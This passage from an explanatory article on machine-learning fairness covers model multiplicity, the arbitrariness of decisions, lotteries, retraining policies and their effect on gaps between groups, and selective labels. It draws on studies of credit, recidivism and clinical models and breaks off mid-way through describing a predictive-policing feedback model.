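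Cooper and colleagues applied the measure to standard research datasets on credit, income and reoffending, and to US mortgage applications from 2017 (244,107 in New York and 576,978 in Texas). They typically trained 101 models for each task and repeated this with ten different splits of the data into training and test sets.

The most arbitrary results came from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in the United States. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models reached a different decision from the majority. For nearly a quarter of all the people in the test data, the models split almost evenly. Logistic regression was much more consistent on the same dataset, with an average of 0.88. In an older census dataset on income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9,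 but decisions about men were more arbitrary than decisions about women.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in which group they make more errors about. One of the COMPAS forests was wrong about 40.5% of non-white people and 31.5% of white people, while another was wrong about 35.2% of non-white people and 42.2% of white people. Their overall error rates were nearly identical, at 37.4% and 37.6%, so a developer who trained only one model could have found a bias against either group.

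### What voting did to the gaps between groups

Cooper and colleagues then let the models vote, and withheld a decision when self-consistency fell below 0.75. At least 87 of 101 models must therefore agree before a decision is issued. They also tried a two-stage version, in which each voter is a combination of many models. The table shows the gaps in error rates between groups, in percentage points.

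| Task and groups | Type of error | Average of single models | Voting | Two-stage voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | False negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and other applicants | False negatives | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, white and non-white people | False positives | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

They conclude that most of these datasets are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness technique, and that earlier researchers often found unfairness because they examined only a few models. The table supports a narrower claim about voting, because voting shrank some gaps and widened others. The COMPAS and mortgage gaps were already small when averaged over single models, although any one model's gap could be far from that average.

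The gaps are also small partly because of how the paper counts errors. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it reports an overall error rate of 33%, a false-positive rate of 14% and a false-negative rate of 19%. The last two add up to the first, so each appears to be a share of the whole group. If each covered only the people with the relevant outcome, the overall rate would lie between them. Suppose the invented lender wrongly rejected 100 good risks in each group. Counted the paper's way, the gap would be zero, even though the lender would have rejected 17% of the good risks in group A and 25% in group B. The claim that the datasets are nearly fair is therefore less secure than the findings on self-consistency, which do not use error rates.

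Withholding decisions improves accuracy on the remaining cases, because the models disagree most where they are often wrong. In the older income data, single forests were wrong 17% of the time. With simple voting, the error rate was 8% for the people who received a decision and would have been close to 40% for the rest. But almost half the people in the COMPAS data would have received no decision from the forests, and somebody would still have had to decide their cases.

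### How much models disagree in practice

Later work has found the same problem in medicine. According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a hospital that relies on any single model exposes some patients to predictions that depend on a random seed. The hospital cannot reliably identify these patients from one model's output. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) reports that even a small set of independently trained models tracks established measures of multiplicity much better than a single model.

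Multiplicity can be milder than the COMPAS results suggest. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that has informed decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. On average, two models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models agreed this often even though their weights were quite different, and they disagreed mostly about people near the threshold.

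Similar accuracy did not guarantee this level of agreement. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on average agreement, which models reach when they spread their mistakes as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of their basic scoring models on the test data, the limit is 54%. The actual models agreed far more because they tended to be wrong about the same people. One reason may be that every model had to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation and keep gaps between groups small, which left fewer models to choose from. The 91% is not directly comparable with the COMPAS figures because Singh and Castillo did not resample their training data.

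### Whether arbitrary decisions are unfair

Suppose two applicants have nearly identical finances and predicted repayment chances of 71% and 69%. The lender approves the first and refuses the second, but training the model with a different random seed would have reversed the result. If like cases should be treated alike, only a relevant difference between the applicants can justify treating them differently, and the seed has nothing to do with either of them. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal version of this objection. Under US credit law, lenders are expected to justify refusals, which is harder when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

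The lender can reply that it applied one rule to everybody, and that any threshold separates people who are nearly alike. Jain, Wang and colleagues also reject the label "arbitrary" for such models. They follow the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. An accurate model serves those purposes whatever its seed, but Jain, Wang and colleagues accept that using it may be unfair for other reasons.

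Creel and Hellman see the main wrong as being shut out of opportunities altogether. As Meyer and colleagues summarise their argument, one employer's odd criteria do little harm because a rejected applicant can try employers with different criteria, but if every employer uses the same software, the same people fail everywhere. Suppose half of all equally good lending models would refuse a borderline borrower. If five lenders train their models independently, the chance that all five refuse is 1 in 32. If they share one model, it is 1 in 2. The average number of refusals is the same in both cases, but the borrower is much more likely to get no loan when the lenders share a model. There is some evidence of this in hiring, where Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes repeat applicants whom one vendor's algorithms rejected everywhere more often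 than expected.

According to this argument, variety among lenders protects applicants, but the argument is weaker where people have no alternative. If a town has only one hospital, or only one agency grants a benefit, a single arbitrary refusal can leave a person without care or without the benefit.

### The case for lotteries

If chance already influences borderline decisions, a decision-maker could use it deliberately. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend this for goods that cannot go to everyone who deserves them. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and their chances of survival are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney,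 although that patient's claim is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of the claims gives both patients a chance. Another reason for a lottery is that the survival estimates are uncertain and may rank the patients in the wrong order.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If one patient had a 99% chance of survival and another had a 1% chance, the second would occasionally win. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore allow a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to people with the strongest claims and draws lots among those near the cut-off.

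They used Swiss records from 2003 to test how much accuracy is lost by using lotteries. The exercise offered help to a quarter of unemployed people, aiming to reach those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest scores was right 63.3% of the time, and allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. In another version, they trained 11 models, gave places to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter, and allocated the remaining places by lottery, with each person's odds based on how many models ranked them there. With random forests, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery and reduced accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.1%. They also simulated several institutions choosing among the same people. In one set-up with at least three institutions, giving up about two percentage points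 of expected accuracy reduced the share of people rejected by every institution by more than 20%.

A lottery can also fit the principle of treating like cases alike better than a threshold does. The definition by Dwork and colleagues compares people's chances. Under a threshold, the applicants at 71% and 69% have chances of 100% and 0%. A lottery whose odds change gradually could give them chances of 52% and 48%. Their outcomes may still differ, but their chances are similar, as the definition requires.

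The argument depends on scarcity, so a lender that can fund every sound application has less reason to draw lots than a hospital with one kidney. Jain, Creel and Wilson also exclude criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a judgment on their own case and does not compete for a limited good.

When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with their basic models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy improved from 65% to 71%, though part of the improvement may come from a difference between the training and test data. About 55% of people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, so the basic models probably overestimated risk, and any move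 towards leniency would have improved accuracy.

Meyer and colleagues asked laypeople what should happen when equally good models disagree, and choosing by lottery was the least popular option. Respondents also disliked using one model and ignoring the disagreement, and most preferred to leave the decision to a human expert. The survey measured what people would accept, so it doesn't settle whether a lottery is fair.

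### Whether people are any more consistent

Human experts are inconsistent too. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite research in which trained judges often disagreed about the same case, and in which judges departed from their own earlier decisions in similar cases. Handing borderline cases to a person may therefore replace one source of arbitrariness with another. Human inconsistency also weakens the complaint against models, since a different loan officer might have given a refused applicant a different answer.

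One advantage of human inconsistency is that different people make different mistakes. An applicant whom one officer misjudges may do better with the next, while a shared model repeats its mistake. Jain, Creel and Wilson still do not consider human variation a substitute for a lottery, because social bias concentrates bad outcomes on marginalised groups. A designed lottery can match people's chances to their claims, but nobody can ensure this when the variation comes from officers' moods and prejudices.

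A related problem arises in medicine when patients are treated using different versions of the same system. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that change over time is not in itself inequitable, since they hope good regulation will ensure that updates improve care. They worry more about differences between hospitals at the same time. One hospital's copy may stop improving while others continue, leaving its patients with an effectively obsolete system. They also see a problem for consent when a system helps to deliver treatment, as in robotic surgery, because a patient who returns after an update or moves to another hospital may face risks that the standard information does not describe.

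They acknowledge that doctors already adapt to new methods and to equipment that varies between hospitals, but think adaptive systems may change too fast for doctors to keep up. How much change over time they tolerate depends on who benefits. An update can improve care on average and still reverse a correct decision about a particular patient.

### Choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models

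Multiplicity also gives developers a choice. The invented lender could replace its model with one that makes the same number of mistakes but distributes them differently:

| | Present model, A | Present model, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good risks approved | 480 | 320 | 460 | 340 |
| Bad risks approved | 80 | 120 | 60 | 140 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% | 52% | 48% |
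| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Under the alternative model, the gap in approval rates falls from 12 points to 4, and the ratio between them rises from 0.79 to 0.92, above the American four-fifths benchmark. Both models approve 800 good risks and 200 bad ones in total, so the lender loses nothing by switching. But the alternative treats good risks less equally, approving 77% of them in group A and 85% in group B, while the present model approves 80% in both.

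*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates when unequal base rates make it impossible to equalise selection rates without losing accuracy. If a perfect model would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, a lender would have to make at least 200 mistakes in 2,000 decisions to equalise the two numbers, for instance by rejecting 200 good risks in group A. At any accuracy up to 90%, it is therefore mathematically possible to close the gap without losing accuracy. A developer may still not be able to find such a model, because the calculation assumes that the lender already knows who would repay.

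*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than the first one. Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search. They trained 100 variants of a model by resampling the training data, picked the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on a second dataset, and evaluated it on a third. On census income data, the search reduced the gap by about 1 point for random forests and slightly improved predictions. For decision trees, it reduced the gap by 4.5 points without clearly worsening predictions. For logistic regression, it reduced the gap by 1.7 points, but predictions became significantly worse. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was small to begin with, the search produced no reliable improvement. A developer may therefore be able to find a fairer model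 that predicts just as well, but has to test whether this is true in each case.

Singh and Castillo searched among models within 1% of the best score on their training objective. In the test year, the fairest of these models had error rates that differed by up to 5 points between groups. This was only slightly better than their basic models, whose largest gap averaged about 6 points that year.

The possibility of an equally accurate, fairer model matters in US discrimination law. According to Laufer and colleagues (2024), if a lender's model disadvantages a group, the lender can defend it by showing that the business needs it. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the business equally well with a smaller gap. But with hindsight, an applicant can almost always construct such an alternative. A rule could approve exactly the past borrowers who repaid and then approve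 every new applicant, which would give it perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how an alternative could reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants. Even a lender that searches in good faith will often miss the best option. In a search using resampled random forests, for example, the chosen model had the smallest gap on the final test only 37% of the time.

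Some fairer outcomes may be impossible to reach with any accurate model. A company with 25 qualified applicants and ten jobs can choose among more than 3.2 million equally good groups of ten. In a healthcare case study, Jain, Wang and colleagues found that the models they sampled missed many of the less discriminatory selections, and that the same people still tended to lose out. One reason is that biased or incomplete data can make every accurate model rate the same qualified people as risky. Changing the random seed or averaging a hundred models with this error does not help those people.

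## What retraining does to groups and to individuals

A lender that retrains its model every year picks one of many equally accurate models each time. Each choice can reverse decisions about particular people and change the gaps between groups. Lenders still have good reason to retrain. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid (0.5 is chance). A model fitted to loans from before 2010 and never updated had an average AUC of 0.61 over the next nine years. Retraining every year on the previous three years' loans raised this to 0.66. They did not measure how either policy affected groups.

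### Four retraining policies

Suppose the invented lender has five years of records, with 2,000 applications from each year. If it never retrains, it keeps the model it fitted to the first year. Full retraining fits a new model to all 10,000 records. Subset retraining uses 2,000 records drawn at random from all five years, and latest-batch retraining uses only the 2,000 from the most recent year.

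The choice is mainly between responsiveness and stability. In group B, 100 self-employed people apply each year. In this example, 40% of them are good risks in each of the first four years and 60% in the fifth, and the lender knows this for rejected applicants too. Full retraining averages the five years and puts the rate at 44%, far below the current 60%. Latest-batch retraining gets close to 60%, but a rate estimated from 100 people is typically off by about five points, so next year's model may shift again by chance alone. If the true rate had stayed at 40% throughout, full retraining would have been the better policy, because 500 records reduce the typical error to about two points.

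A random subset is as out of date as the full records and as noisy as the latest batch. But training on it takes less compute than training on the full records, and it helps researchers separate the effect of having few records from the effect of having only recent ones.

Retraining on short periods of data causes the largest errors for small groups. With one year of data, the lender can estimate group A's overall repayment rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, because 1,000 of its members apply. If the lender retrained every month on the previous month's records, it would see about eight self-employed applicants from group B, and the typical error in their estimated repayment rate would be 17 percentage points. Two or three defaults could then lower the score of every similar applicant until the next retraining.

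### How many decisions an update flips

The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes from one version of a system to the next. It is hard to infer from accuracy figures. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. The update flips 1% of cases if it only corrects old mistakes, but 19% if it corrects every old mistake and makes entirely new ones.

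With yes-or-no decisions, every flip either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose the lender's update raises accuracy from 80% to 82% and flips 10% of its 2,000 decisions. Of the 200 people affected, 120 go from a wrong decision to a right one, and 80 go from right to wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the share of all decisions that go from right to wrong the negative flip rate, which is 4% here. Developers can reduce this rate, but probably not to zero. According to *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), eliminating all negative flips is infeasible even between successive stages of training a single model on a small dataset.

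Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured flips on standard data about income, credit and mortgages. Doubling the training data of an ordinary neural network flipped 4% to 6% of decisions, and adding only the last 5% of the records flipped 0.7% to 3%. AUC was about 0.89 throughout, so a developer who watched only AUC would not have noticed the flips.

Measures of group fairness can miss flips too. Suppose an update rejects 50 good risks in group B whom the old version approved, and approves 50 other good risks in the group whom the old version rejected. The update has reversed decisions for 100 people, but the group's true-positive rate is still 80% and the gaps between groups haven't changed.

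### Four policies tested on children with diabetes

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared all four policies using four American datasets on type 1 diabetes, with 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 weekly observations from glucose monitors. The models predicted whether a participant would have a high-risk week, meaning more than three episodes in which blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

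The researchers split each dataset into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one. At each step they retrained a logistic regression under each policy and tested it on the next batch. They also tested every version on a fixed group of held-out patients, to separate changes in the model from changes in the patients. The table gives average AUC, arbitrariness (a score for how much models fitted to resampled data disagree) and gaps between groups in percentage points. A favourable decision here is a high-risk warning.

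| | No retraining | Latest batch | Random subset | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.59–0.62 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Arbitrariness | 0.10–0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.07–0.08 |
| True-positive-rate gap: sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| – carer's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| – household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Selection-rate gap: sex | 22 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
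| – age | 15 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| – carer's education | 28 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| – household income | 19 | 18 | 17 | 18 |

In Bilionis and colleagues' averages, latest-batch retraining had the smallest subgroup gaps of any policy for sex, and the largest only for age. For education and income, the largest or joint-largest gaps came from not retraining. These results do not support their statement that latest-batch retraining "consistently amplified subgroup disparities". The case for also using older data is reasonable for age and education, but for income the differences are only a point or two.

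The results on accuracy and arbitrariness are clearer. Training on the random subset, which was about the size of one batch, gave an AUC 0.03 or 0.04 higher than training on the latest batch. Adding the remaining records barely raised AUC further, so most of the accuracy benefit of older records seems to come from their variety. The extra records did make the models more consistent, and full retraining had the lowest arbitrariness for every characteristic.

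Even the best of these models was weak. Its AUC of 0.65 means that it ranks a high-risk week above a low-risk one about two times in three. The batches were also small, with roughly 17 to 30 patients each, so splitting one by sex or income leaves perhaps a dozen children in each group. A few unusual children could produce a gap of several points, so I would not use these gaps to choose a policy for another hospital.

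### Whose predictions were unstable

Between consecutive versions, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. When Bilionis and colleagues instead compared models of nearly equal quality at the same step, pairs disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. The flip rate can thus be low even when there is considerable model multiplicity, perhaps because a developer who keeps the same method and most of the same data tends to get a similar model.

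Instability was unevenly spread. The next table shows the share of patients for whom more than a fifth of predictions flipped, the share whose self-consistency fell below 0.75 at some point, and the share for whom the system withheld more than a tenth of its weekly predictions.

| | Frequent flips | Low self-consistency | Many predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 5.4% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
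| Higher income | 3.6% | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Carer with less education | 5.1% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Carer with more education | 4.4% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| Female | 5.2% | 12.9% | 6.8% |
| Male | 4.2% | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| Older | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Younger | 1.3% | 9.7% | 7.9% |

Older children, girls and children from poorer or less educated households had less stable predictions on both measures. The direction of these disparities is more credible than their size. If about half the patients were girls, the one-point difference in flips between the sexes amounts to two or three children. The paper's text also gives the average share of patients with low self-consistency as 31.9%, but the shares for the groups in its table range from 9% to 17%, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

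### Withholding uncertain predictions

A system could refer doubtful cases to a clinician instead of making a prediction. Bilionis and colleagues tested a rule that does this when a new case lies more than a set distance from the most similar cases in the training data. They chose the distance so that the system would withhold only a small share of predictions, for example 5%.

The rule found many of the unstable cases. In several datasets, the patients it referred had more flips and lower self-consistency than the others. Its effect on fairness varied. In one dataset, withholding predictions slightly improved accuracy and narrowed both gaps between richer and poorer households. In another, it left accuracy almost unchanged and narrowed the selection-rate gap between age groups, but widened the true-positive-rate gap.

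The system also withheld many predictions for a larger share of lower-income patients (8.4%) than higher-income ones (5.3%), with a similar difference by education. (According to the paper's text, boys had more predictions withheld than girls, but its table shows the opposite.) Younger children were the least likely of any group to have frequent flips, yet they had predictions withheld more often than older children. This makes sense if the rule detects unfamiliar cases, which need not be unstable. A group that is rare in the training data will tend to look unfamiliar even if its members are predictable.

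How much this matters depends on what happens to the case next. Losing a warning from a model with an AUC of 0.65 may do a child little harm if a doctor looks at the case promptly, but a loan applicant whose case goes to a slow manual queue may lose the house they wanted to buy.

### Updates that aim at overall accuracy

The hospital study by Davis and colleagues, which followed three surgical risk models for ten years, also tested updating. Software watched how well predicted risks matched outcomes across all patients. When the match worsened, it chose between leaving the model alone and three ways of adjusting its probabilities, none of which refitted the model underneath. It updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The effects on the gaps went in every direction:

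| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned nearly to its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened, though both groups' accuracy improved |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stayed about the same, so it ended up wider than without updates |

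The paper's results section reports that updating had no detectable effect on the gap in the pneumonia model's accuracy between men and women, but its discussion section says that updating eased the problem somewhat.

An update can help everyone and still leave a wider gap between groups, as it did for the pneumonia model's calibration. Without updates, the gap between the sexes had narrowed only because predictions for men got worse, so the smaller gap is not a good reason to call the update harmful. Updating improved predictions for both sexes, but more for men. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because men accounted for about 1.58 million of the operations and women for 159,000, so an adjustment fitted to all patients mostly reflects the data from men.

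Retraining a model on new data can improve its overall performance without eliminating disparities between groups. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports this result for models that predict prolonged opioid use, where disparities remained for high-risk groups such as patients already exposed to opioids.

### When a model forgets some groups faster than others

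In continual learning, a model learns from a stream of new data, often without access to the old data. The central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Accuracy may then fall much further for some groups than for others.

Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, trained detectors of faked face images on 11 datasets, in the order the datasets appeared. They then measured fairness on the first dataset, on a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 1. After training on that dataset alone, the gap in error rates between skin tones was 0.12. After all 11 datasets, the gap was still 0.12 for a detector retrained on all the accumulated data, but had risen to 0.45 for one trained only on the latest dataset each time. With six methods designed to prevent forgetting, the gap ended between 0.21 and 0.39.

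The most accurate of the six methods did not preserve fairness. It was still right about 93% of the time across all the datasets, but on the first dataset its gap in accuracy between skin tones was 0.55, compared with 0.41 for the detector with no protection against forgetting.

Scarce data explained only part of this. One type of method keeps a small store of old images to retrain on. Each group's share of the store matched its share of the data, so it held few images of small groups. Another type sends each image to the part of the model that handles the most similar images. It sent images of dark-skinned people to the wrong part more often than images of light-skinned people, although the data contained more dark-skinned people. So collecting more examples from a group may not be enough to protect it.

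Each batch in this study contained a new kind of fake, whereas a lender's applicants this year mostly resemble last year's, so forgetting is probably milder in lending. The diabetes results are consistent with this, since retraining on only the latest batch sometimes produced the smallest gaps.

Das and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work that was more hopeful about continual learning, including *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging* (Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues, 2024). That study trained models in five steps to recognise diseases on chest X-rays, and its results are less reassuring than the contrast suggests. In one of its two datasets, two methods for retaining old knowledge reached almost the same AUC (0.68 and 0.69), but the first left a true-positive-rate gap of 2.8 points between men and women, and the second a gap of 0.1 points. A hospital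 could not have predicted from the methods which gap to expect.

A model trained only on the latest diseases also had a sex gap of just 0.2 points, mainly because it was nearly useless for both men and women (its AUC was 0.55). Ceccon and colleagues rightly exclude such models from their comparison.

### When an update adds information about only some people

Gaps are hard to predict when a model is retrained on the same kinds of data, but it is easier to predict who will lose when an update adds a new kind. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate a model that predicts, three hours after arrival, who will be admitted to hospital. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. In each case, the model put the 20%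 of patients at highest risk on an alert list.

The update caught more of the patients who were later admitted, 38.4% compared with 35.9%. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it caught only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. The loss appeared in every race, age, sex and insurance group.

On average, both models overestimated the risk of patients without results, so underestimation did not cause the loss. Of all these patients, 22.7% were admitted, whereas the ordinarily retrained model predicted 33.9% on average and the updated model a more accurate 26.7%. Doctors tend to order tests for people who look ill, and the updated model learned that untested patients are less likely to be admitted. It could not identify the untested patients who would be admitted anyway, and tested patients with alarming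 results moved ahead of them on the list. When Siddappa and colleagues replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, the loss disappeared.

A lender could do the same thing by adding bank-account records that only some applicants agree to share. If sharing were associated with good repayment, applicants who were likely to repay but kept their records private would rank lower relative to other applicants. If group B members shared less often, they would bear more of this loss, even if the new model never used group membership.

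Siddappa and colleagues largely solved the problem by changing the list instead of the model. They gave untested patients the same share of places as before, which raised the catch rate among them to 18.7% and lowered the overall rate only from 38.4% to 38.1%. But among untested Black patients who were later admitted, the list caught 11.7%, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. Someone also has to decide what share is fair for each group, which cannot be determined from the data.

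### What a developer can know before an update

A developer can estimate in advance how many decisions an update will flip, and to some extent whose. The flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two versions' error rates, but for the invented lender that sum is about 40%. The developer can learn more by training several equally good models on the current data and listing the people they disagree about. In the experiments by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, with ordinary neural networks, these people included 73% to 85% of those whose decisions flipped after a small update, and 47% to 68% after a large one. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that, on eight chemistry datasets, disagreement with just one other model, fitted to resampled data, identified future flips better than the first model's own uncertainty did. A lender could use such a list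 to decide which cases to review before releasing a new version.

There is no comparable forecast for gaps between groups. Full retraining is a sensible default where the population changes slowly, because it gives small groups the most data and produced the most consistent models in the diabetes study. It doesn't guarantee smaller gaps, and it reacts slowly when one group's circumstances change. To find out whether a particular update narrows a gap, the developer has to compare the old and new versions on the same recent cases.

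The developer also needs each group's rates. As Ceross and Zhu (2026) point out in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, a gap can shrink because the better-treated group is now treated worse. If the lender's old version approved 80% of good risks in group A and 70% in group B, and the new one approves 70% in both, the gap has closed, but sixty people in group A who would have repaid no longer get loans, and the approval rate for good risks in group B has not risen.

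## How decisions hide the outcomes needed to check them

To compare true-positive rates before and after an update, a lender has to know which applicants would have repaid, but it learns this only for the people it approves. The invented lender approves 1,000 of its 2,000 applicants and later sees 800 repay and 200 default. It never learns that 200 of the people it rejected, 120 in group A and 80 in group B, would also have repaid. The tables in earlier sections include these 200 people, but a real lender could not have counted them.

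Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because they become known only for people who received a particular decision. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

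### Why a check on approved applicants proves nothing

A lender that has outcomes only for approved applicants might compute the true-positive rate (the share of good risks it approves) from those applicants alone. The rate would be 100% in both groups, 480 of 480 in group A and 320 of 320 in group B, because everyone counted was approved. The gap between the groups would be zero even if the lender had rejected nine out of ten good risks in group B, since the calculation would then give 40 of 40. The false-positive-rate gap would also be zero, because every bad risk counted was approved too.

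In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this for the true-positive-rate gap. They also show that the gaps in accuracy and in the share of qualified people can be zero among approved applicants but not in the whole population. The selection-rate gap doesn't have this problem because it can be calculated without outcomes.

A model can also look much more accurate than it is when it is tested only on approved applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those it approved in the usual way. In a separate simulation, a test on approved applicants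 predicted that about 1% of the loans a model chose would go bad, when the true figure was 21%.

Without further assumptions, the invented lender can infer very little about its true-positive-rate gap. If none of the 560 rejected applicants in group B would have repaid, the group's true-positive rate is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 320 out of 880, or 36%. By the same reasoning, group A's rate is between 52% and 100%. The gap could therefore be anything from 64 percentage points in favour of group A to 48 in favour of group B.

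Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that incomplete records can still support some firm conclusions. When they measure fairness by selection rates, they can sometimes construct an alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To get exact estimates, they must assume that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay, and that everyone had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if loan officers overrule the model for good reasons they don't record, and the second fails for any lender with a fixed threshold.

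### Filling in the missing outcomes with a second model

A lender can train a second model to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, then compute fairness measures on the real and predicted outcomes together. Valdrighi and colleagues work out exactly how the second model's errors affect those measures.

Let *r* be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and *e* the second model's average error on those rejected (predicted minus true repayment rate). For approved applicants, the lender uses the real outcomes, so there is no error. For the rejected share *r*, the estimate is off by *e* on average. The group's estimated base rate is therefore its true base rate plus *r* × *e*. Subtracting group A's estimate from group B's gives

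observed difference = true difference + *r*<sub>B</sub>*e*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*e*<sub>A</sub>.

The invented lender rejects 56% of group B. Suppose the second model is right on average about group A's rejected applicants, but underestimates repayment among group B's by ten percentage points. The true base rates are 40% for group B and 60% for group A, a difference of −20 points. The lender instead estimates a difference of −20 + 0.56 × (−10), or −25.6 points. Of the 560 rejected applicants in group B, 80 would have repaid, but the model predicts only 24.

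The same error makes the lender look generous to group B. The lender counts only 344 good risks in the group (320 approved and 24 rejected), so the group's true-positive rate appears to be 93% instead of 80%, while group A's stays at 80%. A lender that tried to close this apparent 13-point gap would reject more good risks in group B, although the groups' actual rates were equal.

Errors can also hide a real gap, and an algorithm trained to shrink the observed gap may do so by exploiting those errors. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the observed gap and the error term. For example, keeping each within 2.5 points keeps the true gap within five. The lender can't measure the error term directly, but it can estimate an upper limit from approved borrowers, giving more weight to those who most resemble the people it rejects. This works only if the lender has approved some people similar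 to those it rejects.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested how much filling in outcomes helps. They first used it to train models, which they evaluated on loans that Monedo had approved at random. A model trained only on approved applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Their best method, which filled in outcomes for a chosen subset of rejected applicants, raised the AUC to 0.817. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668.

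Kozodoi and colleagues found larger gains when they used the technique to test a model. They kept rejected applicants in the test data and repeatedly drew outcomes for them at random, with odds based on an existing score. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. Monedo fully automated its approvals, which probably helped, because no loan officer's unrecorded reasons affected who got a loan. Kozodoi and colleagues did not compare groups, so a lender could not assume its fairness estimates would improve as much.

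### When police find crime where they look for it

Selective labels do more damage when developers retrain a system on the outcomes its own decisions reveal. Predictive policing is the best-known example. Software uses past incidents to forecast where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they discover, and the software uses these records in its next forecast. Crimes in other areas that nobody sees or reports leave no record.

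Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two areas, North and South, and one officer. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in North and black balls for recorded crimes in South. Each day goes as follows:

1. The police draw a ball at random, and its colour decides where the officer goes.
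2. They put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

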